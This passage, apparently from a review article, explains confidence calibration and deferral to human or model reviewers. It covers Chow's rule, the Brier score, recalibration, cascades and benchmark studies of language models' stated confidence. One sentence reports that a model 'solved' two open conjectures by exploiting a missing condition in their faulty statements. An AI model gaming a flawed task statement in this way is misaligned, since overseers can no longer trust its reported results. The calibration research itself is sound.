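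All of this assumes that the system has access to *p*, but in practice it has only the model's confidence. In the opening example, the system accepted nine wrong answers and deferred 40 cases, for a total loss of 9 + 4 = 13 at *d* = 0.1. Sending all 100 answers to the person would have given a loss of 10. The accepted answers were right only 85% of the time, so Chow's rule would have deferred all of them if it had used their true chance of being right.

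A better reviewer doesn't solve this. The error rate of the whole system is

coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's error rate

and the reviewer affects only the second term. Twelve of the 40 deferred answers were wrong. If the person misses three of them, the system makes 12 errors in total. A perfect reviewer brings that down to nine, and there it stops, because those nine answers never reach anyone.

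The problem is older than language models. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

### Half the Brier score is the excess cost of deferral

The Brier score has an exact interpretation in terms of these losses. Suppose *d* is not known in advance and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The system follows Chow's rule, treating its confidence *c* as the probability of being right, so it defers whenever *d* is below 1 − *c*.

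A right answer costs nothing when accepted and *d* when deferred. Averaged over all values of *d*, its cost is

∫₀^(1−*c*) *x* d*x* = (1 − *c*)²/2

A wrong answer has the same average cost from deferral, plus a cost of 1 at every price where the system accepts it. Those prices make up a share *c* of the range, so the total is

(1 − *c*)²/2 + *c* = (1 + *c*²)/2

With *y* for the outcome, as in the Brier formula, both results equal (*c* − *y*)²/2 + (1 − *y*)/2. Averaging over all answers gives

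mean cost per case = (Brier score + error rate)/2

An oracle that deferred exactly the wrong answers would incur a cost of *d* for each of them and nothing else, so its mean cost would be half the error rate. The system's mean cost therefore exceeds the oracle's by half the Brier score. In the opening example, the system's mean cost is (0.1625 + 0.21)/2, or 0.186. The oracle's would be 0.105, and the remaining 0.081 comes from accepting wrong answers and deferring right ones.

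Tasche gives a short proof of an equivalent result. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result back to 1966 but omits the factor of one half, so its version is correct only for costs twice as large. The Brier curve, described in *Technical Note* (2011), is a useful picture of the result. It plots the cost at each threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score.

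The identity rests on two strong assumptions, that the reviewer is always right and that all prices are equally likely. Few operators are that uncertain about the price. Half of the average comes from thresholds below 0.5, where a check costs more than half as much as the error it might prevent. Somebody using a model to screen contracts or prescriptions would never set a threshold that low. Flores and colleagues report that medical statisticians have made the same objection to the Brier score, because it gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would consider.

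### Two models with the same Brier score

Two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 96 answers a confidence of 1.0, and 16 of those are wrong. It gives the other four answers, which are all wrong, a confidence of 0.

Model A's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Model B's is also 0.16, since its only nonzero squared errors are the sixteen 1s. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would defer all of Model A's answers but accept 96 of Model B's, including 16 wrong ones.

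| Cost of a check (*d*) | Threshold | Model A: total cost | Model B: total cost | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 16.2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 16.4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 20 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Average over all *d* | | 18 | 18 | 10 |

Model B has the lower loss at any threshold below about 0.83, because it identifies four wrong answers and Model A identifies none. Above 0.83 Model A has the lower loss, and at 0.95 Model B's loss is three times Model A's. This reversal is not visible in the average or in AUROC, which is 0.6 for Model B and 0.5 for Model A.

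A strict threshold makes one kind of mistake worse than the other. Compared with the oracle, accepting a wrong answer at threshold *t* adds a loss of *t*, and deferring a right one adds a loss of 1 − *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, accepting a wrong answer therefore adds nine times as much loss as deferring a right one. Variation in confidence below the threshold also has no effect on what the system does. Lowering a wrong answer's confidence from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces its squared error by 0.27, but the system defers it either way. Raising a wrong answer's confidence from 0.89 to 0.91 adds only 0.036 to its squared error, but the system now accepts it.

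An operator who knows roughly what range the threshold will fall in can restrict the Brier score to that range, using a simple method from Flores and colleagues. The method raises any confidence below the range to its lower end and reduces any confidence above the range to its upper end. It then takes the Brier score of these adjusted values, subtracts the score that perfect confidence would get after the same adjustment, and divides the result by the width of the range. For thresholds between 0.85 and 0.95, Model A scores 0.16, as before, and Model B scores 0.29.

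This can also reverse a ranking in real data. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for deciding who should take a preventive drug. Guidelines put the treatment threshold between 1.66% and 3% risk. A model the researchers tuned for a 2% threshold had a much worse Brier score than the others, 0.0415 against 0.0263. When the score was restricted to the range doctors use, that model did best, scoring 0.00055 against 0.00066. The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. It does not penalize a model for misreporting confidence outside the range, so an operator who later moves the threshold has to recompute the score.

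### Why recalibration cannot reorder answers

The natural response to a model like Model B is to recalibrate it by fitting a correction on labelled data that lowers its inflated confidence. A risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves, shows most clearly how much this can achieve. In the opening example, selective risk rises from 15% at 60% coverage to 16.3% at 80% and 21% at full coverage.

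An ideal ranking would put every right answer above every wrong one. Since 79 of the 100 answers are right, it would have no errors up to 79% coverage and a selective risk of 1.25% at 80% coverage. The actual selective risk is 15 percentage points higher than the ideal at both 60% and 80% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) bounds this gap by the sum of five terms: noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, wrong ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. The ranking term is the average chance of being right in the best possible set of a given size, minus the average in the set of that size that the system accepts. Confident wrong answers increase this term because the system accepts them and defers right answers instead.

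Recalibration usually doesn't change this term. Suppose it applies a strictly increasing function *g* to each confidence *c*. Accepting answers with *g*(*c*) of at least *t* is then the same as accepting those with *c* of at least *g*⁻¹(*t*). The system can accept the same sets of answers as before, using different thresholds, so the risk–coverage curve and AUROC stay the same.

For Model B, a good correction would lower the confidence of 1.0 to 0.83, the accuracy of that group, and keep the other group at or near 0. A threshold of 0.9 would then defer everything, which at *d* = 0.1 reduces the total loss from 16.4 to 10. This improvement comes entirely from sending more answers to the reviewer. The 16 wrong answers still have the same confidence as 80 right ones, so no threshold on this confidence, corrected or not, can accept any answers at a selective risk below 16.7%.

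Temperature scaling, the most common correction, is a slight exception when it acts on a full set of option probabilities instead of a single number. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, and the effect on the top probability depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, and another has 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to one. The top values become 0.51 and 0.72, so the second question now has the higher confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that the effect on the accuracy–coverage curve is negligible in practice.

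Changing the order requires information beyond the confidence. In the earlier example of geography and law answers at 80% confidence, a correction that uses the subject can raise the confidence of the more accurate geography answers and lower that of the law answers, and a threshold can then separate them. Similarly, in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on images and text, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking, while corrections that used richer features of the input improved the ranking. A separate threshold for each class of data, as proposed in 2000, works for the same reason.

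### A test on eleven small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves the result about strictly increasing corrections for stated confidence and tests what it means in practice. The eleven open models, which come from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and TruthfulQA (questions designed around common misconceptions). They gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. For each of the 22 pairs of model and test, Shen used 200 questions to fit the corrections and the rest to evaluate them. The right option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so Shen shuffled the options before running the models.

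Shen also proves a limit specific to temperature scaling, which can move a single confidence value towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time, its ECE must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy, whatever the temperature. Eight of the 22 pairs ran into this floor. For instance, Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA, so its floor was 0.276, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283.

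Platt scaling, which adds an offset to the same formula, has no such limit. It cut the ECE of Gemma 3 1B on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling had cut it only to 0.262. But although the model was now well calibrated, its AUROC was 0.516, barely above chance, so deferring its least confident answers would work about as well as deferring answers at random. No model's AUROC exceeded 0.66. High accuracy did not guarantee a useful ranking either, since Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of ARC correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509.

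Stated confidence varied little with model size, and its median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every pair. Larger models were better calibrated because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence.

Shen then looked for thresholds at which the 200 questions gave strong statistical evidence that selective risk was below a limit. At a limit of 20%, only three model-test pairs had such a threshold: Qwen2.5 14B on both tests, and Qwen2.5 7B on ARC. At 10%, none did. Some of these failures reflect the small sample more than the model. Gemma 3 12B made errors on only 11% of the ARC test questions, so accepting every answer would have met the 20% limit, but 200 questions were too few to establish this.

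Thresholds also did not carry over from one test to the other. When Shen applied the thresholds chosen on ARC for five models to TruthfulQA, all five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Temperature scaling fitted to each test reduced the excess for Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but also cut coverage from 99% to 35%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the excess stayed at about 30 points.

These models are small, and stronger ones may rank their answers better. But the proof doesn't depend on model size, so a strictly increasing correction doesn't change the ranking of a frontier model's answers either.

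### A score built for abstention

Because the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold, some researchers have looked for a score that puts more weight on strict ones. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 an error cancels one right answer, and at 0.9 it cancels nine. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is at least *t*. The system answers whenever its confidence *s* reaches *t*, and the score averages the payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

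- a right answer scores *s*
- a wrong answer scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score at stated confidence *s* is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest at *s* = *p*, so it is best to state confidence honestly, as it is under the Brier score.

The Behavioral Alignment Score measures the same decisions as the Brier score but gives more weight to high thresholds. In Chow's terms, accepting a right answer saves *d* compared with deferring it, and accepting a wrong one loses 1 − *d*. Dividing both by *d* gives the payoffs of the Behavioral Alignment Score, with *t* = 1 − *d*. This multiplies the Brier score's weight at each threshold by 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Log loss, as Flores and colleagues show, uses a weight of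 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which emphasizes both low and high thresholds. Both the Brier score and log loss can be derived from decisions, although Wu and colleagues list such a derivation as something they lack. The new score is distinctive in emphasizing only high thresholds.

The Behavioral Alignment Score can distinguish between models that have the same Brier score. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer. Its Brier score is 0.50 whether it states 99.9% confidence in both or 0.1% in both. Its Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45 at 99.9% confidence and almost exactly 0 at 0.1%, where the system would almost never act on the answers.

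Model A scores 0.48, and Model B scores minus infinity because it made errors at 100% confidence. Wu and colleagues avoid infinite scores by capping confidence at 99.99%, which gives Model B −0.51. A cap of 99% would give it 0.21. As with log loss, the choice of cap can determine whether such a model looks harmful or useful.

A system that never answers scores zero, so a negative score means that a user whose threshold could be anywhere would do better to ignore the model. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1, all since overtaken. Every model scored above zero on medical exam questions but below zero on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA (19% and 20%), almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69), and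 nearly equal areas under their risk–coverage curves. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

Wu and colleagues recalibrated five models, which raised their SimpleQA scores to between 0.00 and 0.03 and lowered their ECE from between 0.61 and 0.89 to 0.06 or less. Recalibration nearly solved the problem as measured by ECE, but for making decisions it only moved the models from harmful to about as useful as no model at all, because the corrected confidence was mostly too low for anyone to act on the answers.

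### When confidence is enough in a cascade

In a cascade the reviewer is a stronger model, which makes errors of its own. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for this case. If calling the expensive model costs *k*, the system should defer when

P(expensive model right) − P(cheap model right) > *k*

When the expensive model is always right, this reduces to Chow's rule. When it is right with the same probability *r* on every question, the best policy is still a threshold on confidence, but a lower one. The cheap model should keep the questions on which its chance of being right is at least *r* − *k*. More generally, a threshold suffices whenever the cheap model's chance of being right and its advantage over the expensive model rank the questions in the same order.

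A deferral threshold fails when the expensive model is good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose the cheap model has a 60% chance of being right on a law question and the expensive model has a 55% chance, while on a geography question their chances are 80% and 99%. With a threshold of 0.7, the system defers the law question, which lowers the chance of a right answer, and keeps the geography question, where deferring would have raised it.

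Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers. The small model could recognize every category in a standard collection, while the large one was trained on all the dog pictures but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, deferring based on the small model's confidence worked about as well as a rule that also used the large model's confidence. At 4% and 2% it did clearly worse, because it kept sending pictures of other things to a model trained mostly on dogs. It also did worse when the mix of categories changed between training and testing, and when some categories had random labels, since the large model's answers for those categories were no better than guesses.

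The proposed remedy is a small additional model that uses the first model's output to predict whether the more compute-intensive second model would do better. It helped in all three situations. In one test, though, it fitted its training data closely and did poorly on new pictures, despite being a very small network.

The result that a threshold can suffice holds when the threshold is applied to the cheap model's true chance of being right. A confident wrong answer breaks that condition, and the expensive model can't correct the error, however good it is, because the system never calls it.

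Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, studies cascades of language models and gives a formula for what confidence contributes. Compare deferring the least confident answers with deferring the same number at random, and average the gain in accuracy over every possible share of deferrals. For two models, the gain is

*A*₁(1 − *A*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *A*₂(1 − *A*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and the expensive model. AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence predicts its own correctness, and AUROC₂ how well that same confidence predicts the expensive model's correctness. Suppose the accuracies are 70% and 85%, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence carries no information about the expensive model's errors, the average gain is 6.3 points. If AUROC₂ is 0.7, because both models struggle with the same questions, it falls to 3.8 points.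 Confidence that mainly tracks how hard a question is will send the expensive model many questions that it also gets wrong.

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks. The nine deferral scores came from token probabilities or small trained predictors, not from stated confidence. Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points, and in 118 of 135 comparisons it added nothing. Bouchard then simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9. Allowing a longer cascade improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks when these scores reflected only whether the current model was right, but the improvement did not persist when they also reflected difficulty that the models shared, although AUROC was the same.

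## Benchmarks: how well calibrated frontier models are on unaltered questions

Researchers can tell whether altering questions worsens a model's calibration only if they know its calibration on the original questions. On unaltered questions, recent models range from underconfident to more than 60 points overconfident. Much of that range comes from how hard the questions are and how they were chosen, so a baseline from one test does not apply to another.

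### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ffrench-Constant wrote the 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and keeps them private, so that they can't leak into training data. There are 50 of each type:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
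- high-precision mathematics, where one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- unknowable questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also answered them, with internet access and a minute per question.

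The skill column below is calculated from each model's published accuracy and Brier score. It compares that Brier score with the one the model would get if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
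| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.22 |
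| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 that a random guesser gets by always stating 25%. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had stated 60.6% for every answer, its confidence would have matched its accuracy exactly, but it would have scored 0.239. Judged by skill, four of the five did about as well as such a constant forecast or slightly better, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

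The two leading models also differ in skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score by getting more answers right, while Opus was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or at stating suitable confidence levels. The human tester did best on skill and ECE. But one person's results are weak evidence about people in general, and the gap of 0.002 between the tester and the leading models is smaller than the models' variation from run to run.

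The best models tended to be underconfident, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable questions, strong models usually stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. They may have been following the prompt, which gave that number for guesses. In a deferral system, underconfidence wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't let extra errors through.

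GPT-5 was tested at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy was between 75% and 77% at each, but its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, so more than half of the gain came from better confidence estimates. High effort did not improve the score further. The low-effort score had a standard deviation of 0.016 across runs, so even the improvement from low to standard effort is uncertain.

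Refusals complicate the comparison between companies. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined many word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Such a guess receives an average Brier score of 0.1875, which is far lower (better) than the score for a confident wrong answer.

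### Why hard tests find more overconfidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. But on science trivia and SAT reading questions, where they did best, all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time.

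These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so chance in individual outcomes doesn't affect the result.

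For the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two margins, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by 46, about 56% as much. Psychologists have documented this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy and ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

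The hard-easy effect matters for perturbation experiments because typos and rewordings can make questions harder. Suppose a perturbation cuts accuracy by 20 points and confidence falls with it at the LifeEval rate. Confidence then drops by 11 points and overconfidence grows by nine, as it would on any questions of that difficulty. To show that a perturbation affects calibration beyond making questions harder, an experimenter would need to compare the altered questions with unaltered ones on which the model is equally accurate.

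Models differed widely in how closely their confidence tracked question difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this by the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 0 when confidence tracks difficulty fully and 1 when it doesn't respond to it. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 0.996, stayed about 80% confident whether the margin was one year or twenty. The reasoning models also had a lower ECE (0.037 against 0.150). Reasoning may not fully explain these differences, because the reasoning models were also mostly larger or newer.

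Some of the averages depend on which questions and replies Michael and colleagues excluded. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the law school puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", though some of these may have been among the more honest replies.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

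The way questions are selected can further inflate measured overconfidence. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety assembled the 2,500 expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Contributors could submit a question only if several frontier models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, if the models did no better than chance overall. This filter favors questions that lead models to plausible wrong answers, so the models used in the filter will look more overconfident than they would on equally specialized, unfiltered questions.

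The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the miscalibration term except for differences in how the answers are grouped. Early models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. By late November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The next two entries were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. The third entry's error was close to the roughly 54 points it would have had if it had always given 100% confidence.

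Squaring these errors gives miscalibration of about 0.04 for the second entry and 0.26 for the third. The two would look interchangeable in a table of accuracy alone, but an operator relying on their stated confidence would get very different results. Scale Labs lists no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries.

### Forecasts of real events

Prediction markets supply questions that weren't selected to trick models and whose answers can't be in the training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. All of the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The answer was "yes" for 40% of them, so always forecasting 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24.

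| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill | Mean confidence | Errors above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 80.1% | 27.7% |

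Nel concludes that four of the five models did worse than the constant forecast, and concludes from GPT-5.2's score, the worst of the five, that extended reasoning harms calibration. Both conclusions assume that the models' numbers were probabilities of "yes". The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and then for confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 on 299 of the 300 questions. If those had been probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" nearly every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65.3% of the time. It had evidently answered "no" to many questions and given its confidence in that answer, which Nel's formula counted as confidence in "yes".

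If GPT-5.2's numbers are instead read as confidence in its own answers, its Brier score, estimated from Nel's averages, is about 0.25 rather than 0.433. That is still slightly worse than the 0.227 it would have got by stating 65.3% every time, but much better than a skill score of −0.8 suggests. Three other models show signs of the same confusion. When DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a number of 90 or more, the event happened only 31% of the time, yet only 15% of its answers above 90% confidence were wrong.

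Claude Opus 4.5's score is more trustworthy because its forecasts used the whole range from 0 to 100, as probabilities of "yes" should. With Nel's ten bins, the miscalibration term is 0.020, resolution is 0.034 and uncertainty is 0.240. Chance would produce about 0.006 of the miscalibration. The rest reflects forecasts that were too extreme at both ends. Events that Claude forecast at 5% on average happened 19% of the time, and those at 95% happened 70% of the time.

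The last two columns of the table don't depend on the faulty scoring. All five models' confidence exceeded their accuracy, by 4 to 16 points, and between 15% and 32% of the answers above 90% confidence were wrong. A system with a 90% confidence threshold would have acted on those wrong answers.

### A useful ranking with badly wrong numbers

A model's stated probabilities can be far too high and still show which problems it is most likely to solve. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model stated its probability of success on each before attempting it, so its confidence applied to a prediction of success rather than to a finished answer. It then spent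 up to three weeks trying to settle them.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and the other five had faulty statements, including two that the model had "solved" by exploiting a missing condition. Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model settled nine, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but its actual success rate was 0.103.

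| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Applied to these bands, the partition gives

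0.267 (miscalibration) − 0.010 (resolution) + 0.093 (uncertainty) = 0.350

The small difference from 0.351 arises because probabilities vary within each band. In most of the earlier examples the uncertainty term made up most of the score, but here miscalibration accounts for about three quarters of it. A forecaster who knew the success rate and stated 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093.

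Yet the model's ranking of the problems was informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. Six of the nine solved problems were among the 26 to which it gave a probability of 70% or more, and three were among the other 61. The two results are compatible because dividing every stated probability by six would bring the average close to the true rate without changing the order.

Whether the ranking or the probabilities matter depends on the decision. A mathematician with time for 26 problems needs only the ranking, and would have found twice as many solutions in the top 26 as in all the rest. Most of those attempts would fail, but this would do little harm because a computer can check the proofs. Someone deciding whether to promise a result or fund an attempt needs accurate probabilities, and the model failed on six of the nine problems with a predicted chance of success of 80% or above.

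The ranking is less certain than the miscalibration. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for AUROC is about 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. That approximation treats the problems as independent, but one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Resolution is also small. Replacing each stated probability with its band's actual success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.083, only slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.093.

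Selection probably accounts for part of the overconfidence. The model chose the problems on which it rated its chances at 50% or more. If its estimates are noisy, this selection disproportionately includes problems on which it overestimated its chances. The 51-point gap might therefore be smaller on a random sample of open conjectures.

### Confidence that runs against correctness

On other tasks the ranking itself can fail. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked the models to match each answer to its author and state their confidence. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the weaker models usually attributed it to one of the adults.

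The accuracy and confidence below come from the plainest version of the task, and the correlations from four versions combined.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
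| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to have higher confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Sending their least confident answers to a reviewer would therefore have caught fewer errors than sending the same number at random. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was underconfident by 27 points, so a strict confidence threshold would have sent nearly all its answers to the reviewer, although almost all of them were right.

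GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in its exam answers almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence had no detectable relation to which answers were right. In the conjecture study, which used a version of the same model, average confidence was off by 51 points, but the model's confidence ranking was useful.

Lee describes the work as a case study, and its correlations warrant caution. It used only three texts, chosen because the writing went against stereotypes about age. A model that is most confident about one misleading text and misreads it every time will show a negative correlation, even if its confidence tracks its accuracy well elsewhere. Because the models saw the same texts repeatedly, several hundred responses per model provide far less independent evidence than the same number of responses to different texts would.

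### Agents that rate their own work

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can state their confidence before they start or after they finish. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and had a Brier score of 0.21. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident by 22 and 38 points, with Brier scores between 0.30 and 0.40. On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

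Overconfidence grew by only two or three points on the harder benchmark, although the models' success rates fell by 10 to 24 points. Their predictions therefore fell by at least 80% as much as their success rates, compared with 56% in LifeEval. The hard-easy effect appears in both studies, but its size depends on the models and the task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the agent reviewed its own transcript and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved in recent models, especially Claude. On GAIA, discrimination had not improved noticeably and had worsened in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance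 for choosing which tasks to hand over.

The airline tasks also show that errors in a benchmark can make a model look worse calibrated than it is. Of the original 50 tasks, 24 had faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed them, calibration improved markedly, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong. The same problem could have inflated the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, whose maintainers have spent the past year correcting its questions.

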